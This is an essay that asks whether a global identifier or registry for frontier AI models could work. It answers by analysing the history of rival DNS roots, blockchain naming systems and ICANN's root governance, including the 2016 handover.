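# Could a Single Global Registry or Identifier System for Frontier AI Models Hold Together?

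## What an identifier system does, and the ways it can split

An identifier system gives each thing of a certain kind its own name or number, so that strangers can refer to the same thing without confusion. Passport numbers do this for passports, and ISBNs do it for books. The Domain Name System (DNS) does it for websites and mail servers by turning names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. At the end of June 2026, people and companies held 401.6 million domain names, according to DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026). All of those names depend on one short list at the top of the system.

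No single global identifier system covers frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Could one exist, and would it hold together if the United States, China and the European Union each preferred its own? The DNS and a few other cross-border systems offer some evidence, because companies and governments have strained several of them.

The most obvious use for a shared identifier is incident reporting. If a hospital in Lisbon and a bank in Seoul each report that an AI model leaked private records, readers need to know whether the same model was involved. Product names are a poor guide, since a developer may keep one name through many updates and other firms may resell the model under their own names. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called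 for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Their proposals included shared incident reporting, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Pooled reports are of little use unless they identify models in the same way.

Regulators who order a model off the market, and governments that forbid their companies to use a foreign one, also need everyone who hosts a copy to recognise it as the model in the order. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that knowing which model played a part in a harm can inform the response. Researchers want to be sure that the model they tested in March is still the one people use in June. *FLIPS* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting deployed language models, lists tracking versions after release among the key open questions, especially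 where developers update often. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, require providers to keep their technical documentation up to date. Outsiders could in principle check this, but only if they can tell one version from the next.

### Identifier, registry and standard

An identifier is a name or number that refers to one thing within a given system. For example, "room 12" identifies a single room within a hotel but not across a city. A system's namespace is the set of all identifiers it can issue, and each must be unique. An issuer is a body entitled to assign identifiers. A registry is a maintained record of what each identifier refers to, with facts about each entry. A standard sets a format that many issuers and registries can share, but it doesn't issue identifiers or keep records itself.

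People often confuse the identifier, the registry and the standard, partly because one organisation may manage all three. In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose an identifier for AI systems that write scientific papers. They model it on ORCID, which has issued more than 25 million numbers to researchers so that databases can distinguish people with the same name. The identifier in their prototype is a string such as AICID-5282-9748-4313-4513, which contains no information about the system it identifies. The registry holds a public page for that string, listing the agent's name and type, the underlying model and version, the responsible human operator and the agent's works. The standard consists of the fields that every record must contain and the rules for including the string in the data that publishers exchange. Vidal and Monperrus want a single nonprofit to manage all three.

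That arrangement is not the only option. Several governments could agree on a format for describing models and still keep separate registries, or share identifiers while each keeps most of the facts to itself. A global identifier is therefore a different proposal from a global registry, and it requires far less of the states that join.

Vidal and Monperrus justify their scheme mostly as a way to enforce existing rules. Publishers already have rules on AI authorship, but a submission from an AI author looks just like one from a person, so editors cannot apply the rules systematically. Their scheme lets the operator decide whether a new underlying model needs a new identifier, and deciding what counts as one model is even harder for frontier developers.

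An identifier system also has to link each identifier to the model it names. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes several techniques for this. Developers can train a model to state its name and version, or embed a watermark in the weights of a downloadable model, and researchers are working on ways to infer whether one model descends from another. These techniques help match a model found in use to an existing registry entry, but they cannot create the entry.

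### How the DNS finds a name

The early internet had a registry with no delegation. A centre at the Stanford Research Institute kept one file, HOSTS.TXT, that listed every computer and its address. Administrators emailed their changes, staff edited the file by hand and released a new version once a week, and everyone downloaded it. According to ICANN's *How it Works*, a set of training slides from the nonprofit that coordinates the DNS today, there was no good way to prevent duplicate names, and no two sites ever had the same version of the file. Mockapetris (1987) pointed out in *Domain names* that the load rose with the square of the network's size, because doubling the number of computers doubled both the length of the file and the number of machines fetching it. Local organisations named their own machines but had to wait for the centre to publish the changes.

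Mockapetris's design in that document arranges names as a tree. At the top is the root, which has an empty label. Below it are top-level domains such as com, org and jp, and below those are names such as example.com. A full name lists the labels on the path up to the root, so the top of the tree is on the right. Two nodes with the same parent may not have the same label, so example.com and example.org can each have a "www", but neither can have two. This rule makes every full name unique, and whoever runs a domain only has to check for duplicates directly under it, not across the whole internet.

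Delegation means handing a part of a namespace to another body, which then issues identifiers there on its own. In the DNS this takes a few lines of data. The operator of .com adds records that give the servers responsible for example.com, and from then on the owner of example.com can create www.example.com or ftp.example.com without asking anybody. (DNS engineers also use "registry" for the body that decides what goes into a given part of the tree, as Hoffman and Fujiwara (2024), in *DNS Terminology*, record.)

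When someone types www.example.com into a phone, the look-up follows the delegations down from the top:

1. A small program on the phone sends the name to a resolver, a server that does the searching and often belongs to the user's internet provider.
2. If the resolver has no stored answers, it sends the query to a root server. The root server does not hold the address. It returns a referral, a list of the servers for .com.
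3. The resolver sends the same query to a .com server, which returns the servers for example.com.
4. An example.com server returns the address, 192.0.2.7.
5. The resolver passes the address to the phone and stores the answers it received on the way.

If the user then asks for ftp.example.com, the resolver goes straight to the example.com server. Every name depends on the root, but according to the *FAQ* from the twelve organisations that run the root servers, typically fewer than 1% of queries need fresh contact with it, because resolvers store earlier answers.

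A resolver cannot look up the root, because every lookup starts there. Instead, it relies on a file, usually built into the software, that lists the names and addresses of the root servers. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) concludes that every resolver in effect "delegates" the root to the servers of its choice. Whoever runs a resolver can edit that file and point the resolver at an alternative root, which has a rival list of top-level domains.

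### The network effect and three kinds of rival root

If switching is that easy, something else must keep resolvers on the same list. In *Competing DNS Roots*, Mueller (2001) attributed this almost entirely to the network effect, the gain in a system's value to each user as more people use it. A name is of little use to its owner if only a few hundred people can look it up, and nobody has much reason to point a resolver at a root with few names on it. Mueller called this a chicken-and-egg problem, but he thought some browser makers and governments might escape it. A browser maker could switch millions of users by changing a default setting, and a government whose large population communicates mostly with itself could require its internet providers to use a national root.

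Users can gain the benefits of a network either by all joining one system or by connecting separate systems so that they work together. Which of these is possible depends on what the rival list contains. Mueller distinguished three types, in a scheme he credits to the engineer Karl Auerbach. In each, Root I is the established root and Root C the competitor.

In Type 1 competition the two roots have the same contents. Root C creates a new top-level domain, say .fern, Root I agrees to list it, and each avoids clashing with the other. Every user can reach pine.fern. Mueller compared this to telephone companies agreeing to connect their networks. He thought the established root would refuse until the rival became too large to ignore, because an agreement would let new domains enter through Root C and escape Root I's rules. A related argument from the Internet Architecture Board implies that Type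 1 is one root with two administrators. In its example, two authorities share a domain, and one may assign only names with an odd number of characters and the other only names with an even number. Their names never clash, but they have had to agree on a single set of rules, and so have made a single namespace.

In Type 2, Root C copies everything in Root I and adds names of its own, such as .quill. Root C's users can reach the whole internet and also inkwell.quill, which users of Root I cannot reach.

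In Type 3, the lists conflict. Both roots create .tarn but assign it to different organisations, so trout.tarn may belong to a fishing club in one and a bank in the other.

Mueller drew up grids for Types 2 and 3, and the Type 1 row below follows from its definition. The Type 3 row applies to names under the disputed domain.

| | Root I's names, for users of Root I | Root I's names, for users of Root C | Root C's names, for users of Root I | Root C's names, for users of Root C |
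|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Type 2 | Compatible | Compatible | Incompatible | Compatible |
| Type 3 | Compatible | Incompatible | Incompatible | Compatible |

Incompatible systems can fail users in two ways. In Type 2, the look-up fails and the user sees an error. ICANN's *OCTO-34 Challenges with Alternative Name Systems*, a 2022 technical paper, describes this happening to people who click on an alternative name without the special software it needs. In Type 3, the look-up may succeed but lead to the wrong place. DNS software accepts the first matching records it finds, and the Internet Architecture Board stressed that the protocol gives users no way to discover that a second definition exists, or to choose between the two. In a passage highlighted by the trade news site Domain Incite, the same ICANN paper describes at least four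 competing blockchain naming systems and predicts collisions because nothing coordinates them.

Mueller doubted that Type 3 could last, because customers would stop paying for names that often failed and would drift to one root, probably the larger. But Type 2 can turn into Type 3 even if the rival does nothing. If Root I later creates its own .quill, everyone who bought a name under the older .quill is stranded. Mueller's real example was .hola, which the company New.net was already selling. He noted that the established root would start the conflict in such a case. He and the Internet Architecture Board disagreed over whether having more than one public root was technically feasible. Mueller was right that it was, since rival roots were running when he wrote. The Board's worry that a link could lead different people to different places still holds for Type 3, as Mueller accepted.

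### Three mismatches between registries

Registries of AI models can split in the same ways, and in one more. Suppose two countries each keep a registry of frontier models, called Aster and Birch. Each registry issues its own numbers, and their designers happened to pick the same format.

| Identifier | Entry in Aster | Entry in Birch |
|---|---|---|
| M-101 | Heron | Pike |
| M-102 | Osprey | none |
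| M-103 | Wren | none |
| M-207 | none | Osprey |

Aster and Birch have both issued the identifier M-101, Aster to Heron and Birch to Pike. A clinic in Aster's country reports that M-101 recommends dangerous doses. Officials in Birch's country read the report and suspend Pike, while Heron, which Birch does not list, stays in use. No look-up failed, so nobody has a reason to check. A mapping table, which matches the identifiers of one system to those of another, cannot show which model the writer meant when a report contains only "M-101". Writing "Aster M-101" would solve the problem, but that is a new and longer name, and every report, contract and court order that already uses the short one would have to be updated. The two countries could have avoided this with almost no effort by agreeing on prefixes before issuing any identifiers. Domain names have this protection built in, since each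 includes the labels of its parents.

Network managers sometimes give one domain name two meanings on purpose, so that a company's staff get a different answer from the public. Hoffman and Fujiwara list the practice as "split DNS". It is manageable when one administrator controls both answers, but Aster and Birch have no common administrator.

Osprey has two names, M-102 and M-207. The harm is that no one sees all five of its incidents, because three are on file in one country and two in the other. Nobody suspends the wrong model, though, and adding the line "M-102 = M-207" to a mapping table fixes this, including for old documents. The DNS has a record type for this purpose, which marks one name as an alias and gives the "canonical" name it stands for. It has nothing similar for resolving a collision.

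To map one registry's identifiers to another's, someone must compare what each registry recorded and establish that the two entries describe the same model. If every pair of registries keeps its own table, three registries need three tables and ten need forty-five. If each of the ten instead maps its identifiers to one shared list, ten tables are enough, but that list is effectively a global identifier system.

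Wren appears in Aster but not in Birch. An official in Birch's country who looks up Wren's Aster number, M-103, finds nothing. Searching for Osprey's number, M-102, also returns nothing, but Birch does hold a record of Osprey under another number, so a mapping table would solve that problem. A table can't help with Wren, because Birch shows no number to match. Wren may be below the size at which Birch's law applies, its developer may never have filed, or Birch may keep the entry secret, and the official can't tell which from the failed search. Filling the gap requires a new entry, which takes information from the developer and usually a legal power to demand it.

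People usually notice a missing domain name quickly, because nobody can reach the site and its owner complains. But the AI model Wren runs just as well in Birch's country without a number. Its developer loses no customers and may prefer not to have one, so the network effect that pushes website owners towards the common root gives model developers much less reason to register.

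## Why the alternative internet roots failed

Anyone who runs a resolver can replace its list of root servers in a few minutes, and since the mid-1990s companies and volunteers have kept asking people to do it. Paul Vixie wrote in *Arrogance in Business Planning* (2011) that no rival root had become widely used. Vixie wasn't neutral, since he headed the organisation that runs one of the official root servers, but an estimate from a supporter of one of the rivals is consistent with his claim.

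### AlterNIC, eDNS and Name.Space

In 1995 Network Solutions, the only company that registered names under .com, .net and .org, won the right to charge $50 a year for each name. Many engineers wanted it to face competition. In 1996 Jon Postel, who then administered the root, proposed creating up to 150 new top-level domains, run by new companies. Trademark owners lobbied for fewer, the engineers and would-be operators quarrelled over fees and who had the right to decide, and the plan stalled.

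Eugene Kashpureff and two partners had already founded AlterNIC. It copied the official list, added a few dozen top-level domains such as .xxx and .biz, and sold names under them for $24 a year. A customer could order a whole new top-level domain for the same price. AlterNIC did not change the DNS software, according to *DNS Evolution*, an essay from APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific address registry. But someone still had to edit each resolver's list of root servers, and most people are very reluctant to change such settings. Some rivals therefore tried to recruit internet providers, who could switch all their customers at once, presumably without telling them.

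In July 1997 Kashpureff used a flaw in common DNS software to plant false records in other people's resolvers. Visitors looking for InterNIC, the official registration site, landed on AlterNIC's page, where they could read his protest and click through to the real site. He stopped after three days, then did it again. Network Solutions sued, US prosecutors brought charges related to wire fraud, and he received two years' probation and a $100 fine.

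Karl Denninger, who ran an internet provider in Chicago, led a coalition of providers behind a second root, eDNS. He said the process did not depend on him, because the others would replace his machine if he broke the rules. In *Re: Domain Rant* (1997), a message to a mailing list for network operators, a critic told him that over 99% of people on the internet used the standard root servers "no matter how many press releases you put out". The critic gave no source for the number. The coalition broke up and eDNS closed in 1998. Paul Garrin's Name.Space, which opened in 1997 with hundreds of top-level names, lasted much longer but did not gain many users.

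Mueller blames the failure of this first wave partly on the network effect and partly on the rivals themselves, who had little money and poor business practices and could not work together. The founding of ICANN in 1998 also weakened the rivals, because people who wanted new top-level domains now hoped to get them officially.

### What a buyer got for the money

By mid-2000, only an estimated 0.3% of name servers worldwide pointed at any alternative root. Mueller took the estimate from Joe Baptista, who later worked with one of these roots and had no reason to understate their share.

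If every name server answered for the same number of people, a florist who bought a name in a rival root and printed it on 1,000 leaflets could expect three readers to reach her site and the rest to get an error. She would have to hand out about 230 leaflets for an even chance that at least one reader could open the address. The chance that the name would work for both of two strangers was about nine in a million.

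Lower prices could not make up for this. If a name's value is proportional to the number of people who can reach it, AlterNIC's $24 name was as good a deal as a $50 .com name only once 48% of users could see AlterNIC's names. The one sensible reason to buy earlier was that good short .com names were running out. If the florist valued a good short name ten times as highly as the clumsy .com name still available, the break-even point would fall to 4.8% of users, which was still sixteen times the rivals' combined share.

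Her real prospects were probably worse, because the 0.3% covers every alternative root and they did not all carry the same names. Name.Space's list was incompatible with that of the Open Root Server Confederation (ORSC), a group that pooled the names of several small operators. Enthusiasts also tend to run small servers, while the largest providers, each serving millions of customers, stayed with the official root.

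An internet provider had just as little reason to move first. Switching would have let its customers reach some extra names, but hardly any of those names were in use. One of the better-known rival domains, .biz, held 297 names in November 2000, and five people owned all of them. Switching would also have made the provider's whole service depend on root servers run by a small and possibly short-lived organisation. Neither buyers nor providers lost anything by waiting, which is Mueller's chicken-and-egg problem.

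### The .web and .biz decisions

ICANN first invited bids for new top-level domains in August 2000 and charged a non-refundable $50,000 per application. According to Mueller, 43 organisations asked for nearly 300 names. The board chose seven in November. Two of the names under discussion already existed in rival roots, and the board treated the two differently.

Chris Ambler's small company, Image Online Design, had been running .web in an alternative root when Afilias, a consortium that included Network Solutions, asked ICANN for the same name. Vint Cerf, a board member and one of the internet's original designers, objected that Image Online Design was already using it. Another member, Hans Kraijenbrink, replied that ICANN should not recognise claims from outside its own process. The board narrowly sided with Cerf. It gave Afilias .info instead and encouraged Image Online Design to wait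 for the next round.

ICANN's board gave .biz to a joint venture of NeuStar and Melbourne IT, ignoring the .biz that Leah Gallegos was already running. Denninger had started that registry in 1996 and later abandoned it. Gallegos told the US Congress in February 2001 that ICANN was driving her out of business.

Mueller writes that she took over .biz in the spring of 2000, well before ICANN asked for bids, but ICANN's *Keeping the Internet a Reliable Global Public Resource* (2001) puts the takeover at about July, by which time the first companies had told ICANN they wanted .biz. It dates her first public registrations to 23 October, three weeks after applications closed. Of the 297 names, 178 belonged to the president of her own company. ICANN concluded that she had opened .biz to get the domain without applying for it. In 2005 John Palmer, who ran a server for another rival root, was still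 writing that ICANN had stolen a domain with thousands of registrants. ICANN's figure is more reliable because it comes from a count, though ICANN had every reason to show that her claim to .biz was weak.

People who had invested in a rival name learned that its survival depended on a vote they could not predict. An address held by one of Gallegos's customers now led to one site for users of her root and to a different site, or none, for everyone else. In Mueller's terms, the official root had turned Type 2 competition into Type 3.

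### New.net buys an audience

New.net tried to solve the chicken-and-egg problem with venture capital. Its founders had bid unsuccessfully in November 2000. In March 2001 they announced 20 top-level domains, including .kids and .travel, and by July they were promoting 30. ICANN's reply describes three ways an ordinary user could reach these domains.

1. New.net paid internet providers to install its software. The software watched for look-ups that ended in one of New.net's domains and sent them to New.net's own servers. Customers had to do nothing.
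2. A user could install a browser add-on. When the user typed toys.kids, the add-on silently turned it into toys.kids.new.net, an ordinary name under .net that any resolver could find. This worked for websites but generally not for e-mail.
3. A user could point a computer at New.net's root, which copied ICANN's list and added to it.

ICANN estimated that the deals with providers reached fewer than 10% of the world's internet users. New.net's paper, *A Proposal to Introduce Market-Based Principles into Domain Name Governance* (2001), gives no user numbers and claims only that users had "widely embraced" its names and a few other naming schemes. Even if the true share was close to 10%, more than nine readers in ten could not have reached the florist's address. Still, that share would have been some thirty times the rivals' share of name servers a year earlier. Most of the largest providers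 turned the money down. Although one figure counts users and the other counts name servers, they suggest that paying providers worked far better than waiting for volunteers.

New.net argued that ICANN had created an artificial scarcity of domains. It said the committee that looks after technical standards should not also choose which names exist, just as one cable company should not choose which channels people may watch. It wanted companies to launch whatever domains they liked, and ICANN to add a domain to the official root almost automatically once enough unrelated people were using it. Until then some names would fail for some users. New.net thought this was acceptable because a system could be stable for the people inside it without working for everybody.

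ICANN answered by comparing domain names to telephone numbers. Callers expect a number to reach the same person every time, and they would lose trust in a service that sometimes connected them to somebody else. ICANN's stronger objection was that if early use earned a place in the root, nothing would stop a company from launching 1,000 or 100,000 domains and claiming every good word in the language. New.net's proposal required a minimum number of real users but left the number to ICANN, and the .biz case shows how easily a handful of people can fill a register.

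ICANN had a weaker case when it said that nobody knew whether the DNS could handle many more top-level domains. New.net could quote Vixie, a fierce critic of rival roots, as saying that software could handle a million top-level domains as easily as a million names under .com. ICANN has since added more than 1,200 top-level domains in a single expansion.

### Rivals that clashed with each other

According to Mueller, none of the rivals created a domain that conflicted with ICANN's, which he took as evidence that they wanted to add names without disrupting the existing ones. ICANN seems to contradict him in its reply to New.net, where it reports that just two other alternative roots, PacificRoot and Name.Space, already offered or had earmarked over 80% of New.net's domains. If the percentage refers to all 30 domains, that is at least 25 names.

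Both statements can be true, because Mueller was counting conflicts with the official root and ICANN was counting conflicts among the rivals. The pattern makes commercial sense. A root that redefined .com would be useless to its own customers from the first day. Redefining a Name.Space domain did New.net no harm, because almost none of its customers would ever type a Name.Space address. New.net argued in its paper that a sensible company would avoid any ending that was already "widely registered", but that reasoning gives small rivals no protection. ICANN conceded that the damage might be slight as long as most owners of these names were speculators.

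Vixie thought the clashes would have grown worse if any rival had succeeded. He expected a profitable alternative root to attract imitators, each selling the same names to different providers, and thought being first would give it no advantage. That last claim is probably too strong. The network effect that protected ICANN's root would also favour the largest rival, so the number of imitators might well have fallen back to one or two, though customers would have suffered from the clashes in the meantime.

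Separate registries of AI models would start out more like New.net and Name.Space than like New.net and ICANN. None would be so large that a newcomer would obviously hurt itself by reusing its numbers, so the registries could not count on commercial caution to keep their identifiers distinct.

### Technical fact or policy choice?

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design, argued for a single root in May 2000. Two people can communicate, the Board reasoned, only if they use the same symbols with the same meanings. On a public network, people constantly pass names to strangers, so every name must have one meaning everywhere, including outside the group that uses it. The DNS achieves this by giving each domain, including the root, a single maintainer. The Board called this "a technical requirement, not a policy choice".

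It also pointed out that the root is unusually hard to move. Other DNS data expires and refreshes itself, but the file that resolvers use to find the root servers does not, and at many sites it was years out of date. A resolver with a mixture of old and new entries cannot tell which servers are genuine if they disagree, so a bad root server is very hard to get rid of.

Mueller objected that the Board had run together three questions: whether several roots can exist, whether they should, and what to do about them once they do. Several plainly did exist. He saw the second question as a trade-off between extra names and some failed look-ups, on which engineers have no special authority. On the third, he compared the Board to someone who tries to make crime policy by repeating that crime is bad. ICANN could have listed the rivals' domains, avoided them, or deliberately duplicated them to drive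 the rivals out, and the Board's statement gave no help in choosing among these options. He also did not think a legal ban would work. It would need a treaty and might outlaw useful new technology along with the rivals.

Vixie made a more specific technical argument in *Putting Multiple Root Nameserver Issue to Rest* (2005). Resolvers reuse stored answers without recording which root they came from, because the designers assumed there was only one. If two parties claim the same domain, their answers can mix. Karl Auerbach, whose classification of rival roots Mueller had borrowed, replied that he had run machines on other roots for years, had watched for this mixing, and had never seen it. He accepted that similar queries should get similar answers but denied that this required a single root.

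Auerbach's experience is weak evidence about the case Vixie had in mind. The roots available to Auerbach mostly copied ICANN's list and added to it, so a stored answer about example.com was correct whichever root it came from. The danger arises when the roots' entries conflict, and Mueller agreed with the Board that somebody has to coordinate the top of the tree. It does not follow that ICANN must do it, or that it should admit seven new names rather than seven hundred.

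In July 2001, ICANN published the principle of a single authoritative root as official policy in a document called ICP-3. Its chief executive, Stuart Lynn, maintained that the document only reaffirmed existing policy. Two law professors, Michael Froomkin and Jonathan Weinberg, formally asked ICANN to reconsider because the document had bypassed the process through which ICANN's members were supposed to make policy. Most rival operators probably cared little about the procedure, since their names were failing for lack of users.

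### A copy with the same names

Markus Grundmann, a German engineer, started the Open Root Server Network (ORSN) in 2002 so that Europeans would depend less on a root under American control. It sold nothing and added no names. Its thirteen servers, most of them in Europe, copied ICANN's list of top-level domains every day but kept any that ICANN deleted. In a political crisis, its operators could stop copying and run on their own list.

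Vixie, who had called other rivals pirates, joined ORSN in 2005. His article *Why I Am Participating in the ORSN Project* (2005), on the industry site CircleID, distinguishes a second set of names from a second set of servers. ORSN's users got the same answers as everybody else, but from different servers, so they faced no chicken-and-egg problem.

ORSN closed at the end of 2008, reopened in 2013 and shut for good in May 2019. Its compatibility probably contributed to its failure. Providers gained nothing by switching to ORSN in normal conditions, and the emergency that would have justified the effort never came. A state that fears being cut off has stronger motives than a volunteer, and it can order its providers to switch.

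### Names on blockchains

The latest rivals keep their registers on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, so they need no company to record who owns each name. Namecoin began in 2011 with names under .bit. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) followed in 2017 with .eth, and then came Handshake and Unstoppable Domains, which are not limited to one ending. Most of the sizes below come from an undated essay by APNIC Labs.

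| System | Names it issues | Reported size | Clash with the main root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namecoin | Under .bit | No significant use | Only if ICANN adds .bit |
| ENS | Under .eth | 1.6 million active names (March 2026) | Only if ICANN adds .eth |
| Unstoppable Domains | Under many endings | 2.6 million | Possible for any ending |
| Handshake | Any top-level name | 7 million names, 140,000 "unique domains" | Has already happened |

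The ENS figure is from Urbelis (2026), writing to ICANN on behalf of ENS Labs, which develops the service. APNIC Labs gives 406,000 for ENS, but counts only "primary names". APNIC Labs does not explain how Handshake's figures of 7 million and 140,000 relate to each other, so Handshake's size is unclear. The DNS has about 250 names for every active .eth name.

These numbers also reflect sales more than reach. Most browsers cannot open a blockchain name without an extension or special settings, so the florist would be little better off than in 2000. Unlike the older rivals' names, an .eth name from ENS can stand for a cryptocurrency account, which makes it useful among people who trade in that currency even if nobody else can look it up.

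Software that recognises a single ending such as .eth looks up those names in the other system and sends all other names through the DNS. The internet's standards body has reserved some endings for special uses, including .onion for the privacy network Tor, but not .bit or .eth. Names in Handshake have no shared ending to mark them. Handshake's designers set aside the top-level domains that already existed, but this could not prevent clashes with domains added later. Urbelis told ICANN that Handshake names had already collided with domains in the official root. Handshake names can also clash with those of Unstoppable Domains, and APNIC Labs sees no clear way to settle such cases. The company Freename has begun to compile names from four blockchain systems, including its own, into files that DNS developers can read. This makes the names easier to find but does not determine who owns a name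 that two systems have sold.

ENS Labs itself supports ICANN's single-root policy but objects to how ICANN checks for name clashes. ICANN's tests, built to catch names that leak out of company networks, rely on traffic that reaches DNS servers. A name that resolves through a browser extension never produces such traffic, so millions of existing registrations could go undetected. ICANN answered in its *Summary Report Name Collision Procedure Documentation* (2026) that the procedure already contained the safeguards commenters wanted. ENS Labs competes with some of the firms that its proposals would burden, but the gap it describes follows from how the tests work.

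### Did scarcity create the rivals?

Mueller explained this activity by arguing that rival roots grow when the main root refuses new names and decline when it seems ready to admit them. He based this explanation on the events in the first three rows of this table, so the later rows can be used to test it.

| Period | Main root | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | Postel's plan stalls | AlterNIC, eDNS and Name.Space open |
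| 1998–mid-2000 | ICANN raises hopes of new names | eDNS closes, others stay marginal |
| Late 2000–2001 | ICANN picks 7 of nearly 300 names | New.net opens |
| 2002–2011 | A handful of additions | New rivals appear, none takes off |
| 2012–2016 | More than 1,200 additions | The controversy fades |
| 2017–2025 | No new applications | Blockchain names spread |
| 2026 | 1,610 applications go forward | Blockchain firms apply to ICANN |

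The decade after New.net partly supports the thesis. New rivals appeared, among them Public-Root, whose backers claimed in 2005 to have the support of the Turkish government and the internet provider Tiscali. But no rival prospered, even though ICANN admitted very few names for ten years, the best conditions a rival could have hoped for. The scarcity of names explains why people kept founding alternative roots, but it did not bring them users.

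ICANN's 2012 programme for new top-level domains received 1,930 applications for 1,409 different names (IP Twins, a domain-management firm, 2026). ICANN later added more than 1,200 names, according to CircleID's *ICANN Opens New gTLD Applications for First Time Since 2012* (2026). The Internet Governance Project, Mueller's research group, wrote in 2016 that the dispute over rival roots had faded as the programme went on.

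The alternative roots may also have faded because ICANN's new names overlapped with theirs. Name.Space had applied to ICANN for 118 domains in 2000 and received none. In 2012 ICANN charged $185,000 for each name, so the same list would have cost almost $22 million, and Name.Space did not apply. Other companies applied for 189 of the names it was already using. Name.Space sued ICANN and lost on appeal in 2015. The judges found no evidence of an illegal conspiracy (*Ninth Circuit affirms name.space v. ICANN*, 2015, a mailing-list copy of the opinion). They said that a more open root might be better policy, but that the US government had left that choice to ICANN and Name.Space remained free to run its own root. Murphy (2015) noted in *New gTLDs not an illegal conspiracy, court rules* that ICANN had by then added .space itself, and that the address name.space belonged to the company that ran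 .space.

The 2012 round gave the public new names but did not give Name.Space what it wanted. Mueller's evidence better fits a narrower claim, that rivals come from would-be operators whom the main root has shut out. This claim also helps explain the blockchain years. Ordinary buyers had more endings to choose from than ever, which on the simple version of the thesis should have kept rivals away, but a company that wanted to run its own ending had no way to apply for one between 2012 and 2026. Scarcity is only part of the explanation, since some blockchain users want a register with no operator, which ICANN could not provide by adding endings. The narrower claim is a warning about the entry rules for a shared list of AI models, because developers or governments that cannot get a model listed, or cannot afford to, are the most likely to start a second list.

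The 2026 round, at $227,000 an application, is a cleaner test because the rivals can now apply, and many said they would. Domain Incite counted dozens of announced bids from organisations, mostly blockchain businesses, that planned to sell names under their own brand. Some were already selling blockchain versions. The consultancy D3 was to receive $5 million in cryptocurrency for one bid, according to Domain Incite's *D3 to get $5 million in crypto to apply for .ape gTLD*. Like New.net and Name.Space, these firms would rather be in the main root than compete with it. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) reports that ICANN published a final list of 1,610 applications on 17 November 2026, of which 709 compete with others for the same or a similar name. The applications have not yet been approved, so some blockchain firms may still lose their names to someone else, as Gallegos did.

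ICANN is working out how the main root and a blockchain system could share a domain ending. The study group it convened in June includes people from Unstoppable Domains, ENS and Verisign, the operator of .com, according to *ICANN's Technical Study Group on New gTLD Integrations with Alternative Naming Systems* (2026). The group's initial report (2026) classifies a link between the two as a registry service under ICANN's existing rules. The blockchain firms could still keep their own ledgers, but the connection would be subject to ICANN's review.

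## How the single root survived disputes between governments

A government can order every internet provider in its territory to use a particular root, whereas companies that sold rival domain names had to win users one provider at a time. Several governments have objected to American control of the official root, and projects in China and Russia have shown how a country could replace it. Yet no country has put a conflicting list of top-level domains into general use.

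The single root may have survived for several reasons. The network effect may mean that a state would lose too much by leaving a system everyone else uses. Most server software comes with the official list built in, so staying takes no effort. Each state already has its own country-code domain, such as .fr or .cn. The root list may hold too little to be worth fighting over. The people who run it have refused to use it as a punishment, and the United States gave up its formal control in 2016.

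### Who edits, approves and distributes the list

The root list gives the names and addresses of the servers for each of more than 1,400 top-level domains, with data for checking that the servers' answers are genuine. It contains nothing about who may register a name under .fr or what a website may publish.

Suppose the operator of Portugal's .pt installs a new server. Before October 2016 the change went through four steps:

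1. The operator sent a request to ICANN, whose staff checked that it came from the people responsible for .pt and that the server worked.
2. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, authorised the change.
3. Verisign edited the list, signed it with a cryptographic key and published it.
4. The organisations that run the root servers copied the new list.

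A US government chart, *Proposed Process Flow No. 3*, shows an "Administrator" between ICANN and Verisign. That step has since been removed, and the others remain. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, now handles requests to change the root zone, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). Kane writes in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* that Verisign carries out ICANN's decisions, runs its own checks and publishes the root zone at least once a day.

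According to Verisign, twelve organisations run the root servers under thirteen identities, lettered A to M. There are thirteen because that was how many addresses reliably fitted into one 512-byte reply. Many machines can now share one address, and by June 2023 there were 1,708 root servers worldwide. The Internet Governance Project credits Vixie's work on this technique with calming, for a time, the dispute over which countries had a root server.

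Another safeguard is that ICANN and Verisign hold separate signing keys for the list. ICANN uses a master key to approve Verisign's working keys for about three months at a time, and Verisign signs the list with those. Verisign could therefore publish a false list only for a while. ICANN could sign a list by itself, but would have to persuade the root server operators to load it from somewhere new. CircleID's *ICANN Gets the Root Zone Too*, a post from before the list was signed, argued that whoever held the keys would win any dispute, but wrongly predicted that ICANN would hold them all. On 11 October 2026 ICANN changed the master key for only the second time since signing began in 2010, and every resolver that checks signatures, in whatever country, had to accept the new one.

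The operators long cooperated out of habit, and ICANN's *Model MoU for Root Nameserver Operations* records that nobody had written their arrangements down. In January 1998 Postel asked them to copy the list from his computer instead of the official source, and eight of the twelve did so until the US government made him stop. Users noticed nothing, because the two lists had the same contents.

### What the United States gave up in 2016

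The NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would hand over its role, less than a year after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. ICANN's chairman denied that the two were connected. Over the next two years, ICANN's members drew up new arrangements, and ICANN and Verisign tested the new editing system in parallel with the old one. ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* (2016) describes the contract the two signed on 28 September 2016, under which Verisign would maintain, sign and distribute the list for eight years at a nominal fee. After three years, ICANN's community could insist on a different contractor.

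Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop the handover in Congress, and four state attorneys general asked a federal judge to block it. The judge refused on 30 September, and the government's contract with ICANN expired that night. In an announcement that Jett (2016) circulated as *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*, ICANN promised that users would see no difference.

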